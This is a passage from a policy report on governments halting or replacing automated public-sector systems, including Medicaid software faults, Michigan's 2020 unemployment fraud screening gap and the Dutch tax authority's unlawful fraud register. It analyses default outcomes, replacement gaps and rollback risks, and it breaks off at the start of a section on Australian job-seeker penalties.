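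The new process also had a harmful default while it was running. Under Medicaid rules, people who appeal in time against a cut keep their existing care until a hearing. Three recipients appealed in time but still lost all or part of their care for two to three months. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), they alleged that the department's computers cut services within ten days of sending a notice unless staff in several divisions entered information to prevent it. Entering the information took at least three working days, and the plaintiffs said about 30 people lost services because staff had not done so in time.

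The department conceded that interrupting the three plaintiffs' benefits was a mistake. It agreed to a $460,000 settlement, including $120,000 for each plaintiff (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023). If the computers worked as the plaintiffs alleged, the reverse default would have been safer, with an appeal automatically freezing the cut until a member of staff acted to let it go ahead.

### Medicaid renewals in 2023

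In 2023, federal officials had to stop another fault in Medicaid, in many states at once. During the pandemic, Congress had given states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled, and enrollment grew from about 63.8 million to 86.2 million in three years. From April 2023, states could again remove people who no longer qualified.

Before a state asks members for documents, it must check whether records it already holds, such as wage data, show that they still qualify. If they do, the state must renew their coverage without further questions. If the records are not enough, the state sends a form, and members who do not return it can lose coverage even if they are still eligible. Officials call this a procedural termination.

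The systems in many states made this check for a whole household instead of for each person, even though children qualify at much higher incomes than adults. In the typical state, the limit for children was 255 per cent of the federal poverty level, while in most states the limit for adults was no more than 133 per cent. If a mother and child had an income of 200 per cent of the poverty level, the records would confirm that the child still qualified but not whether the mother did. The state should have renewed the child's coverage and sent a form about the mother. The faulty systems asked for information about both, and if the form did not come back, both lost their insurance.

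On 30 August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services sent every state a letter titled *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (CHIP is a related programme for children). States with the fault had to stop the affected procedural terminations immediately and restore coverage from the date it had ended. A state that could not quickly tell which members of a household had wrongly lost coverage had to reinstate the whole household. It could not make people prove their eligibility for the period they had missed.

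While programmers repaired the software, the letter also allowed states to review the affected families by hand, suspend their renewals, or extend their coverage for up to twelve months. A state that chose suspension but could not identify those families had to suspend all renewals, so families kept their coverage while the state worked out whom the error had affected.

On 21 September the same agency announced, in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), that 30 states had reported the fault and nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later gave lower figures in *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024). It reported that 29 states had the fault and about 420,000 people in 28 of them lost coverage. The other state corrected the error before removing anyone. Fifteen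 states each reinstated fewer than 5,000 people, and two each reinstated more than 50,000. Federal officials required 15 of the states to pause procedural terminations and told GAO that everyone affected had coverage again by January 2024.

The 2018 Arkansas case and the 2023 renewal error both involved unlawful software in the same health insurance programme, but the stoppages had opposite effects. In 2023 officials stopped terminations, so people who would have lost their insurance kept it. Australia has similarly paused penalties for job-seekers while payments continued. In Arkansas, however, the court stopped the only method the state said it had for awarding care. The 2023 figures count people with and without coverage, but not the appointments or medicines that people missed before their coverage was restored.

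Pausing terminations keeps some ineligible people enrolled. GAO describes a similar result from a separate defect in California's system, which kept about 175,000 ineligible people on Medicaid. A pause also creates a backlog, but here people keep their insurance while they wait. According to the federal letter, states might need to extend their renewal schedules by the length of the pause to avoid a surge of cases that could cause more wrongful losses of coverage.

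An emergency stop can also leave faults in the system. In early 2020, some states added manual overrides to their systems to keep people from losing coverage during the pandemic. GAO reports that these overrides later caused the software to skip checking existing records for some members. A state that freezes adverse decisions in a hurry needs to record exactly what it changed so that it can undo it later.

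### Three ranking tools and what replaced them

When a deployer stops a ranking tool, nobody loses a payment that day, and the effects are harder to see. Three governments withdrew such tools between 2020 and 2023. Each replaced its tool with another way of choosing cases, and the replacements ranged from a new sorting tool to random selection.

#### UK visas

Campaigners objected to the use of nationality in the Home Office's streaming tool, which gave visa applications a traffic-light grade. They also objected to a feedback loop in which applicants of a "suspect" nationality were more likely to be refused, and those refusals were then used to justify keeping the nationality on the list (Monckton Chambers, 2020).

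The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020 and, according to Statewatch (2020), promised a redesign by 30 October. It used an interim process in the meantime, so applicants did not have to wait for the redesign. Civil Service World reported that two classes of application went forward without sorting, and that staff sorted the rest by personal attributes such as evidence of previous travel, but not by nationality.

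The interim process lasted much longer than the Home Office had planned. The Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023) shows that staff used a revised "interim" version from November 2021 until April 2023, when the department renamed it. The new name refers to an application's complexity instead of its risk. A minister, Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*, told Parliament that neither the old tool nor the new one used artificial intelligence, so the change replaced one set of rules with another.

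The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) studied the replacement between December 2022 and January 2023 for *An inspection of visit visa operations*. EIN, an immigration law information service, put the volume of visit visa applications at over 1.29 million in the first nine months of 2022. ICIBI said that the new process appeared to be "generally accurate in directing work". The Home Office welcomed the inspectors' recognition that it had "designed out" the ethical problems of the old tool.

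Accurate routing sends complicated applications to the officers who should handle them, but it does not show whether people of the nationalities once marked red now wait less or receive fewer wrongful refusals. A simple comparison of the months before and after August 2020 could not show this either, because the pandemic had disrupted travel. Wrongful grants and refusals are also hard to count, partly because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have gone home on time. A later report, ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, agreed that the new process contributed to efficiency but noted that the effectiveness of visa refusals is hard to prove.

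#### Child welfare in Oregon

Oregon's tool helped child abuse hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. It used records of past cases to estimate the risk to a child, and showed the worker a score. The state stopped using it at the end of June 2022, amid concern that tools of this type could worsen racial disparities. Hotline workers switched to Structured Decision Making, which other child welfare agencies already used. It recommends a response based on the answers to a set of standard questions.

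Oregon planned this change and had a new procedure ready when the old one ended, and reports continued to reach a person who could act on them. The default outcome was therefore much less dangerous than in Arkansas. It is unclear whether Oregon has compared how children fared before and after the change. A useful comparison would measure how often children came to harm within, say, a year of a report that staff decided not to investigate. It would also count investigations that found nothing, separately for each racial group. A fall in the number of investigations would not show whether the change had helped, since staff could be disturbing fewer innocent families or missing more children in danger.

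#### Student grants in the Netherlands

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. To find students who were only pretending to have moved out, it used a risk profile based on their type of education, age and how far their address was from their parents' home. Students with a high score were more likely to receive a home visit. In June 2023 journalists reported that most of the students accused of fraud appeared to have a migrant background. DUO stopped using the profile and began choosing students for checks at random.

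An investigation published in March 2024 found that the profile had discriminated indirectly while it was in use. It is unclear whether DUO has measured how removing the profile affected the amount of fraud. Random checks make this measurement possible, though they may catch fewer people. Suppose that 3 per cent of students misreport their address, and that a profile could find a group in which 10 per cent do. A thousand visits guided by the profile would catch about 100 students, while a thousand random visits would catch about 30. But DUO could use the random visits to estimate the rate among all students, which it could not do by visiting only those with high scores. If it repeated the random checks each year, it would learn whether fraud had risen since it gave up the profile.

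## Controls that depend on one another: Michigan's fraud screening in 2020

In the spring of 2020, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relaxed several of its fraud safeguards within a few weeks, which unintentionally disabled another. Its screening software still ran every evening, but by then the agency had already paid some of the claims.

The cause was that one control worked only because another was in place, and the people changing the system did not realise this. Suppose the imagined housing office checks bank details overnight and its finance department pays people the next morning. If the department switches to instant payments, the money will leave before the check runs, even though nobody has changed the check.

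The fullest account of the Michigan case is a forensic review by the consultancy Deloitte, published in November 2020 by the agency's parent department (Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity, 2020). Deloitte interviewed 24 people and read emails, policies and the paperwork for about 50 software changes. It did not test the screening software or verify the state's data, so the review is better evidence of what changed and when than of how much fraud each change let through.

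### How the screening worked

The software, called Fraud Manager, ran each evening on the claims that had arrived that day. It compared each claim with six main criteria and flagged anomalies, for example in the address. A flag blocked payment until a staff member had investigated.

That was early enough because the agency held each new claim for ten business days before any payment. The agency had created this hold so that employers could confirm or dispute claims, but it gave Fraud Manager time to run as well. Claimants also had to certify that they had been out of work in the weeks they were claiming for, which they normally did about two weeks after filing.

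### March and April 2020

Before the pandemic, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency received about 5,000 claims a week. In the spring of 2020, weekly claims peaked at more than 388,000, five times the record from the 2008 recession, according to the agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020). On 18 March the agency began to remove the 10-day hold because many employers had closed and could not answer its questions. The hold ended completely on 31 March.

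The agency also let people backdate their claims further. Previously, a claimant with a good reason could file up to 14 days late. The governor extended this to 28 days, and the agency then accepted ordinary claims backdated to 1 March because people could not get through by phone to file. A new federal programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance excluded. It allowed claims to be backdated to 2 February.

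A backdated claim covers weeks that have already passed, so the claimant can certify them immediately. Without the hold, a thief could file in the morning, certify ten weeks of unemployment in the afternoon and have the payment approved before Fraud Manager ran that evening. Deloitte dated this gap from 31 March, when the hold ended, but the department's covering letter dated it from 5 April, when the wider backdating began to take effect.

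On 30 March the agency had also reassigned its 76-person investigations unit, many of them to answer phones. Even when Fraud Manager flagged a claim in time, few people were left to look into it.

Next, on 13 April, the agency deliberately switched off all of Fraud Manager's checks except the one for suspicious bank routing numbers, because they were flagging too many honest claims. It kept running some checks outside Fraud Manager, including a comparison with Social Security records.

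It also turned off a comparison with the state's driving licence records, and on 24 April it cleared the claims that this comparison had blocked. Some of these claims were also blocked for other reasons, such as a Social Security number that did not match, and those blocks should have stayed in place. Because of a coding error, the bulk clearance paid these claims anyway. It also paid claims that Fraud Manager's remaining criteria had blocked.

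Some officials were worried at the time. On 3 April the agency's head of internal controls wrote to colleagues that the agency was "relaxing a number of requirements" to pay people quickly. The group decided not to raise its concerns with the parent department. Three days later, the state's technology department warned in a document that the changes needed more development or testing, but the agency's leaders never signed the document.

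Agency policy required a form recording who had reviewed and approved each software change. Deloitte could not find one for nine of the 18 changes it cited, including the removal of the hold. A signed form might not have exposed the problem, since the managers signing it might not have known about the connection either. Staff probably would have found the problem if they had filed a backdated test claim with a detail that Fraud Manager was supposed to flag, and watched whether the system approved payment before the evening.

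### The stop in May

On 11 May a woman reported that someone had used her identity to claim benefits, and officials began to discuss restoring the checks. Three days later the US Secret Service warned states about a Nigerian fraud ring that was using stolen identities. On 18 May the agency's staff warned about PUA claims that Fraud Manager had flagged only after payment, including six that used the same bank account.

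The agency had taken about seven weeks to notice the gap. The next day it stopped all outgoing payments and closed the gap by reprogramming Fraud Manager to run as soon as a claim arrived. On 27 May it estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion on higher-risk claims before screening them.

After the repair on 19 May, a claimant could still file, certify and have a payment approved on the same day, with the screening in between, so honest claimants whom the software did not flag had gained nothing from the gap. The repair could achieve little at first because most of Fraud Manager's checks were still off. The agency began to restore them on 22 May.

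In the same month the agency blocked 640,000 claims because it had difficulty verifying the claimants' identities. About 340,000 of these claims were already being paid, and the other 300,000 had not yet received a first payment. The department said resolving them by hand would take at least twelve months at the usual pace. That implies a capacity of no more than about 12,300 cases a week, so even a moderate flow of new cases would have added months to the wait. The agency had earlier paid too many people without checking them, and it was now leaving hundreds of thousands of people without money, many of them presumably honest.

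Michigan responded by making it easier for claimants to prove their identity. Since 11 April, staff had been able to settle identity questions by phone. Under a policy of 5 June, claimants had to correctly answer four of five questions about details such as their date of birth, address and most recent employer. Two managers objected within days that a thief who had bought a stolen personnel file might know most of the answers.

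From 14 June the software cleared certain identity problems automatically once the claimant had uploaded a document. On 29 June the agency cleared further types of case in bulk, after estimating that 7 to 8 per cent of them were fraudulent. At that rate, releasing 1,000 claims would pay at least 920 honest people and 70 to 80 fraudsters. Whether this was reasonable depends on how long the honest claimants would otherwise have waited, which the department estimated at a year or more for the whole group. Some of the claims released on 24 April and 29 June have since turned out to be fraudulent.

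### Restoring the controls

| Control | Removed or weakened in 2020 | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before payment | 31 March, by accident | 19 May |
| Most Fraud Manager checks | 13 April | 22 May to 29 June |
| Investigations unit | 30 March | In part on 22 May |
| Limits on backdating | 16 March to 9 April | Managers reviewed long claims from 11 June |
| Documents as proof of identity | 11 April | 28 July |
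| 10-day hold | 31 March | 24 September |
| Comparison with driving licence records | 24 April | Still off on 23 October |

Several of these controls were weaker or faulty when restored. The investigations unit restarted with 17 to 20 people and did not fully recover until January 2021, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a reply to state auditors. Deloitte and the agency also found that programmers had miscoded some of the reactivated checks, including one for out-of-state addresses. A rollback therefore needs testing as much as the original change did.

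The emergency staffing created another weak point. At the peak, more than 1,800 contractors were helping the agency, and prosecutors charged one of them with releasing hundreds of fraudulent claims, worth over $2 million. The contractor lost the job on 17 June but kept access to the system because nobody had properly told the staff who controlled it. The agency discovered this on 30 June.

### Larger first payments

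Backdating also raised the amount that a successful fraudster could collect at once. Before the pandemic the largest possible first payment was $1,448, or four weeks at Michigan's maximum of $362. By 25 July 2020 it had reached $19,450, according to Deloitte. This covered 25 weeks of PUA since 2 February and 17 weeks of a federal supplement of $600. The components actually add up to slightly less:

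25 × $362 + 17 × $600 = $19,250

Nobody could have collected that much while the gap was open, because fewer weeks had passed. By the middle of May a PUA claimant could claim for 15 weeks, seven of them with the supplement:

15 × $362 + 7 × $600 = $9,630

This was still more than six times the old maximum. Together, the changes were worse than a list of them would suggest, because backdating let claimants collect the money before the evening screening and also increased the amount.

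### How much fraud the changes caused

In 2020 the agency expected fraud losses in the "hundreds of millions" of dollars. A second Deloitte report estimated in December 2021 that the agency had paid $8.4 billion to $8.51 billion on potentially fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent jobless claims*. About $2.7 billion of this went to likely impostors. About $5.6 billion went to real claimants who appeared to have misrepresented their eligibility, according to the State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021).

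The changes to the controls probably explain only part of the sum. Roughly two thirds of it went to people using their own identities, and checks on addresses or bank accounts may not catch someone who gives a real name and lies about having lost work. More than 97 per cent of the suspected fraud involved federal programmes. One of these, PUA, was new, and for its first nine months claimants did not have to provide evidence of their earnings.

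*COVID-19* (2022), by the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, examines 214 claims in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. Auditors judged 22 of the 98 PUA claims likely to be fraudulent, but only three of the 116 claims for ordinary unemployment insurance. This difference is strong evidence that the design of PUA mattered, because the same four agencies handled both kinds of claim.

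Organised criminals were also attacking unemployment agencies across the country. Ohio reported paying out more than $3.8 billion and California at least $20 billion, according to Michigan Public. These losses do not show what Michigan would have lost with its safeguards intact, because other states had relaxed theirs too. In the federal auditors' survey, 54 per cent of the states that responded said they had temporarily suspended some payment controls to pay people faster.

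The $1.5 billion estimate from May 2020 is the closest available figure for the accidental gap. It is less than a fifth of the later total, but it counts claims that looked risky, not proven fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency conceded in 2023 that, without the sequencing error, its tools would have flagged, before the first payment, a group of fraudulent claims that auditors had selected. A separate figure for the missing filters would be hard to produce because the two faults overlapped from 13 April until 19 May, when many claims could have escaped through either.

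Fraud fell after the agency restored its controls, but this is only suggestive evidence that the controls caused the fall. Likely impostors received 9.7 per cent of payments between March and October 2020 and 0.46 per cent over the following year, while the share involving likely misrepresentation fell from 20.1 to 0.11 per cent (WGVU News, 2021). Screening before payment probably helped. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA Stops New Wave of Imposter Claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2021), the agency held about 100,000 suspicious new PUA claims for identity checks in April 2021 without paying any of them. But fraud also became less profitable when the $600 supplement ended in July 2020, and Congress later required PUA claimants to document their work.

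Even the total fraud rate is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated that 3.9 per cent of the pandemic benefits Michigan paid between late March and September 2020 were fraudulent, compared with 19.2 per cent in California. Deloitte's two rates for Michigan over roughly the same months add up to almost 30 per cent. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The federal auditors classified 67.9 per cent of Michigan's payments as improper, largely because its PUA form omitted questions about whether the claimant was able and available to work. Their sample was also small for estimating a single state's rate.

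### The agency's case

Michigan's unemployment rate rose from 3.6 per cent in February 2020 to 24 per cent in April. In guidance of 10 April, the federal government told agencies to prioritise speed but also reminded them to limit fraud. On 4 June, two weeks after the agency had closed the gap, 20 state representatives complained that people were waiting weeks for a response and asked the governor to replace its leaders.

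The agency's director told legislators in May that Michigan ranked second among the states in the share of claims it had resolved and third in the share it had paid. According to later federal figures, however, Michigan made 66 per cent of first payments in ordinary insurance on time between April 2020 and March 2021. The federal standard was 87 per cent, and at least 19 states did better than Michigan. For PUA, the figure was 84 per cent. These figures cover a whole year, including the months after Michigan blocked the 640,000 claims, so the state may well have been quick at first.

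The agency was also right that some of its checks were poor. The comparison with driving licence records failed for people who had out-of-state licences, had mistyped a number or had changed their name when they married. Michigan's claimants had already suffered from false findings of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and another wave of wrongful blocks would have left people without income when few employers were hiring. The agency had good reason to turn this comparison off, and had still not turned it back on in October. But it was wrong to clear the blocked claims in bulk without making sure that the other blocks stayed in place.

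In December 2021 the governor issued the State of Michigan's *Executive Directive 2021-14* (2021), which requires the agency to use Fraud Manager or similar software consistently. The agency may no longer suspend the software without approval from the head of the parent department. This rule would probably have applied to the checks that the agency switched off on 13 April. It would not have prevented the accidental gap, because Fraud Manager was still running every evening. Preventing that gap would have required a rule against paying any claim before it was screened.

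## Stopping without a lawful replacement: the Dutch tax authority's fraud register

Michigan's agency closed the gap in its screening within a day or two of finding it. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, switched off an unlawful fraud register on 27 February 2020, and in 2026 it was still rebuilding the work the register had supported. In between, it left most reports of possible tax fraud unused.

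This delay is a replacement gap, the time between a system's withdrawal and the day a lawful replacement takes over the part of its work that the service still needs. A backlog, by contrast, is a number of cases. If the service needed nothing that the system did, there is no replacement gap, however long the system stays off.

### What the register held

The register was called Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud signalling facility". It grew out of paper notes and spreadsheets at local tax offices, according to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2020), the Dutch finance ministry. Official accounts give its launch year as 2012, 2013 or 2014.

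Staff made an entry when they noticed something odd in a tax return or an application for benefits, which the authority also paid. They also entered tips from the public and reports from other public bodies. The authority later analysed about 340,000 entries for *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan*, its account of how it informed the people listed. The most common reason for an entry was a deduction for medical costs, with 48,796 cases. Another 14,259 entries recorded only that a municipality had asked for someone's details, for example to assess a benefit claim. The authority says such requests were not a sign of risk, but it kept them in its fraud register.

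FSV made no decisions, so it barely counts as an automated system. Staff consulted it, and an entry could prompt them to take a tax return out of automatic processing and examine it by hand. With FSV off, a return went through unless another check caught it.

### How a listing hurt people

About 5,000 staff could open the register until May 2019, when the authority cut the number to about 1,000, according to *Rapportage verwerking van risicosignalen voor toezicht* (2020), a review the authority commissioned from KPMG. Each department recorded signals in its own way but could read every other department's, so staff could easily misread them. Staff had almost no way to record that a suspicion had proved wrong, and false or outdated entries stayed in the register. Some entries mentioned a person's nationality.

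Combined with other information, a listing could lead to repeated questions and demands for evidence, especially for people on benefits, though it did not automatically lead to closer supervision. People whom staff had marked as acting with intent or gross negligence fared worse, because the authority could refuse them a personal payment plan, which might leave them unable to get help with their debts. In the benefits department, which was also responsible for the childcare benefits affair, staff sometimes ticked the box for fraud before finishing their investigation.

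KPMG concluded that, as far as it could establish, FSV was not the main cause of people's financial losses, because staff also drew on other sources. This is hard to confirm because the software kept too little record of its use for anyone to determine later who had viewed or downloaded an entry.

The privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in October 2021 that the register was unlawful in several respects. It called FSV a blacklist and fined the tax authority. Its *Advies omgaan met signalen en meldingen over vermoedens van niet-naleving* (2026) summarises the faults: the register held fraud signals of very uneven quality about a quarter of a million people, a very large group of staff could consult them, and the tax authority kept them for far too long. But the regulator also accepts that the tax authority sometimes needs such reports to levy the right amount of tax and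 may in principle use them, so the law left room for a replacement.

### Thirteen months of warning

The authority completed its first privacy assessment of FSV in January 2019. The assessment covered only the software, not what staff did with the information. Even so, the Ministry of Finance later acknowledged that the conclusions should have gone to its data protection officer at once. The officer received the assessment only in February 2020, after journalists had started asking questions, and advised against continuing to use FSV. The authority switched it off within days.

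In their first letter to parliament about the register, on 2 March, the two responsible ministers at the Ministerie van Financiën (2020) wrote that the decision should have come much earlier and should not have needed questions from the press. An earlier decision would have spared the people on the register another year of exposure. The authority could also have used the thirteen months since January 2019 to design a replacement.

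### Where the reports went

The authority kept receiving fraud reports after it switched off FSV. In April 2020, ministers described an interim arrangement under which the staff directly involved would still act on a report that gave immediate grounds for an investigation. The authority would also pass reports to bodies such as the public prosecutor where a duty or an agreement required it. Staff put every report into a "data vault", which they could add to but not read. Ministers hoped to have all of these reports handled once a procedure was approved, and acknowledged that this was urgent because fraud reports lose their value with time. The authority also set aside the reports already in FSV.

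In July 2020 the tax authority went further and halted the whole process for handling such reports in its department for small and medium-sized businesses, because it could not be sure the process complied with privacy law. In October it had no date for restarting the process. The Belastingdienst's *FSV* (2020), another letter to parliament, lists what happened to several other systems that KPMG or the authority itself had questioned at the time.

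| System or process | Problem | Position in October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model for detecting VAT carousel fraud | Combined data could reveal whether someone was Dutch | Repaired and restarted after two weeks |
| Model for issuing VAT numbers | Possibly unlawful use of data | Safeguard added without a stop |
| Car database | Excessive data and weak security | Off, but three programs that used a little of its data had restarted |
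| Fraud reports about businesses | Compliance not assured | Off, with no restart date |

Unlike the VAT fraud model, the reports process had no single fault that programmers could remove. To make it lawful, the authority had to decide who could receive a report, how to judge its reliability, what staff could do with it and when they had to delete it.

The authority's first attempt at a replacement was the Tijdelijke Signalenvoorziening, or "temporary signals facility". Its privacy assessment covered the receipt of reports but not how staff would use them or what could then happen to the people concerned, although the risk of discrimination lies mainly in choosing whom to investigate. The 2019 assessment of FSV had been too narrow in much the same way. The regulator advised against using the new system, and the authority never used it.

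In early 2023 the authority started again with PFMI, a programme for tax reports and information flows that was meant to bring reports back one type at a time. The authority identified about forty types that it wanted to use again.

### The fast track that failed

The department for small and medium-sized businesses did not want to wait for PFMI to reach what it called urgent reports. These came from bodies such as the public prosecution service and the Labour Inspectorate, and concerned suspected serious tax abuses, some linked to organised crime, labour exploitation or human trafficking. The department set up a separate project to design a lawful process for them more quickly, but after a year, in May 2024, it decided not to use the result.

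The Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane, which oversees the tax, benefits and customs services, studied this failure in *De fraudeaanpak en privacy puzzel*, published in June 2025. Its researchers read the project's letters, memos and advice, and interviewed 15 employees. They built a timeline, compared the participants' views of the project and of one another, and drew a causal diagram of how the factors behind the problem affected each other.

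One of the loops in the diagram starts with public pressure on employees both to obey privacy law and to act on fraud. The longer the project took, the stronger this pressure became and the more the two aims seemed to conflict. Some employees wanted to start with a controlled process that might not yet meet every legal requirement, while others wanted full compliance first, even if urgent reports had to wait longer. This disagreement made decisions harder, which delayed the project further.

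Interviewees said the authority was afraid of breaking privacy law again. They described discouragement and a kind of cramp in the organisation, brought on by caution. The fear is understandable, because a second breach could have led to another fine and another scandal, while a report left in a vault was unlikely to embarrass any one person.

Roles were also unclear. Officially, the department that handled the reports was responsible for using data lawfully, central departments set the standards, and the data protection officer's staff supervised both. In practice, one central department had nobody available when the project began, and staff in the department that handled the reports did some of the central departments' work. Many people joined only briefly or for one part of the project. Some believed one department had changed its advice from positive to negative for no reason, while others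 thought the two pieces of advice were about different questions. Employees also disagreed about whether urgent reports needed a separate project.

The Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane found no single cause, but saw fragmentation as the common factor. This explanation is plausible and fits the regulator's complaints about unclear responsibilities. But it rests on 15 people's recollections of a failed project, and the researchers had no similar but successful project for comparison, so they could not show how much time clearer roles would have saved. Their published findings also do not include the number of urgent reports that went unanswered.

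### The position in 2026

In March 2025 the responsible minister told parliament that a lawful process was ready, although some practical steps remained and suitable software was due only later that year. By January 2026 the authority was handling five of the roughly forty types of report, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens:

- reports from a justice ministry agency about the misuse of companies
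- suspicious transactions passed on by the tax authority's investigation service
- reports from the Financial Expertise Centre, a partnership of public bodies
- reports from prosecutors about seized cash
- official reports from the Labour Inspectorate

Some types of report may be much more common than others, so five of the forty types may not make up an eighth of all reports. The authority's staff are again receiving at least some reports from prosecutors and the Labour Inspectorate, the two bodies named as sources of urgent reports.

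In February 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) confirmed that the process was limited to reports from public bodies. The tax authority was still inviting the public on its website to report tax fraud, but tips from individuals and businesses are outside the PFMI programme. The ministry said it had completed three linked privacy assessments, this time covering the whole process, and still planned to automate part of the process. The automation could take some time, because Eerenberg (2026), the minister now responsible, wrote in a September 2026 letter that the group of IT systems that includes this process would gradually have more room for new work from 2029, a year later than planned.

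Replacing the register took five years or more for some reports, and others still have no replacement. It is unclear whether anyone has worked through the reports in the vault. Many are probably too old to be useful, since Dutch law generally gives the authority five years to reassess a tax return. A tip about income earned in 2018 would have lost most of its value by the end of 2023.

### Nobody has measured the missed fraud

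The government has published no estimate of the fraud that went undetected because of the gap left by the register's withdrawal. Parliament has asked for priority in tackling fraud and for a plan to reduce the compliance gap, the tax that people and businesses owe but do not pay (Belastingdienst, 2026). Eerenberg replied that the compliance gap was already relatively low and that more checks alone would not easily reduce it. However, a low total could still include large losses in a few serious cases.

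An estimate would need three numbers:

missed tax = reports set aside × share that would have led to a correction × average correction

The authority could count the reports in its vault. The share that would have led to a correction and the average size of those corrections are harder to find, because FSV rarely recorded what became of a report even when it was running. Both greatly affect the estimated loss. If 10,000 reports had gone unused and 5 per cent would have led to an average correction of €4,000, the loss would be €2 million. At 20 per cent and €20,000, it would be €40 million. The authority could narrow the range by having a small, authorised team investigate a random sample of new reports and record the results.

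Besides any lost money, the shutdown may have harmed victims of exploitation. The prosecutors or labour inspectors who had reported these cases already knew about them and kept their own powers, but the victims lost whatever a tax investigation might have added, such as the discovery of hidden wages or profits.

### Keeping the data and writing to the people listed

The authority could not simply delete the register, FSV, because the people in it had a right to know what it had recorded about them. On FSV's last day in use, the authority removed some of the data, as its own assessment had recommended, and then switched the system off. It had kept a backup from the day before, which it stored with a second backup in a secure environment for investigators. From July 2020, a few employees could use the backup that still held the removed data to answer people who asked to see their records. By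 mid-September, the authority had received 245 such requests.

While answering them, staff discovered that entries "deleted" from FSV over the years had been moved to an archive of about 4,000 entries, which ordinary users could not see. The archive was poor data protection, but it meant the authority could now give people an almost certainly complete answer. The authority says it keeps FSV data only for research and legal purposes.

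Parliament asked the authority in January 2021 to tell people they had been in the register, and in April to tell them why. Finding the reasons by hand would have taken about 25,000 working hours. Instead, software searched the free-text notes for 3,848 terms and found 79 per cent of the reasons, and staff found the rest. But 17,641 letters initially gave the reason as "Dagboek PIT", the name of an older register that the entries had come from. Further research found an actual reason for only 2,124 of these.

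The Belastingdienst reports that it sent 276,661 letters between March 2021 and September 2023. That figure is probably the number of people who received at least one letter, because its figures for the separate mailings add up to about 460,000. It could not reach some people, mostly because it had no address for them or they had died. Those who got an explanation received it between one and a half and three and a half years after the switch-off.

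### SyRI, which few people missed

In the same month, a Dutch court stopped another fraud system with far less disruption. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The government did not appeal.

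Public bodies had used SyRI in only a handful of neighbourhood projects since its legal basis took effect in 2014. Press reports in 2019 said that these projects had uncovered no new cases of fraud, and Rotterdam had already abandoned its project that year. Removing SyRI left little or no gap to fill because municipalities and benefit agencies continued to check claims using their own methods. By contrast, several departments of the tax authority routinely used FSV to record and look up reports.

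### Was the shutdown to blame?

Most of the evidence suggests that the authority was right to switch FSV off and that slow rebuilding caused the gap. Keeping the register on would have left some 250,000 people exposed to suspicions that staff could not reliably correct. The regulator accepted that a lawful process was possible, and the delays the inspectorate described came largely from the authority's own organisation.

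But the authority could have foreseen that rebuilding would be slow. In July 2020 KPMG could not compile a full list of similar processes at the authority because the authority's records were too incomplete. By October the authority was planning to check about 600 processes and 800 applications against privacy, security and archiving rules. It was therefore unlikely to produce a lawful replacement quickly, and it needed a fallback that could last for years.

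One option was to keep FSV off but have a small team with restricted access handle well-documented reports from public bodies, such as a prosecutor's report of seized cash. The interim arrangement of April 2020 partly did this, before the authority halted the wider process in July. Such a team might not have met the legal requirements at the time, since the fast track later tried something similar and failed. However, the fact that the authority now handles five types of report suggests that it was legally possible. Tips from neighbours or former partners are much less reliable and could have waited with less risk of leaving a serious case untouched.

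## Pausing one kind of decision at a time: Australia's job-seeker penalties

The Dutch tax authority halted its whole process for handling fraud reports when it could not be sure the process was lawful. Australia's employment department took a narrower approach with the software used to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Between July 2024 and July 2025 it paused penalties one kind at a time and kept paying benefits. This default was good for most of the people concerned, because they kept their money. But the first pause did not stop some benefit cancellations, and more than two years later the department had restarted only some of what it had paused.

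### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Australians on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and carry out other tasks, which the government calls mutual obligations. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who don't meet them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heavier penalties. Contracted private companies, known as providers, deal with most job-seekers and record when they fail to meet their obligations.

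The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes how penalties escalate. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider holds an interview to check whether the person's tasks suit them, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. The first failure in that zone costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third, usually the person's eighth failure overall, cancels the payment. The person then has to reapply and go four weeks without payment.

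Payments can also stop much earlier. After a failure, people in the Green and Warning Zones have five business days to give a valid reason or get back in touch. If they do neither, the system suspends their payment until they reconnect, and then pays them the missed money. In the Penalty Zone the suspension is immediate. A separate legal provision allows cancellation if a suspended person has not reconnected within four weeks, so a payment could end after one failure instead of eight.

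### "Must" becomes "may"

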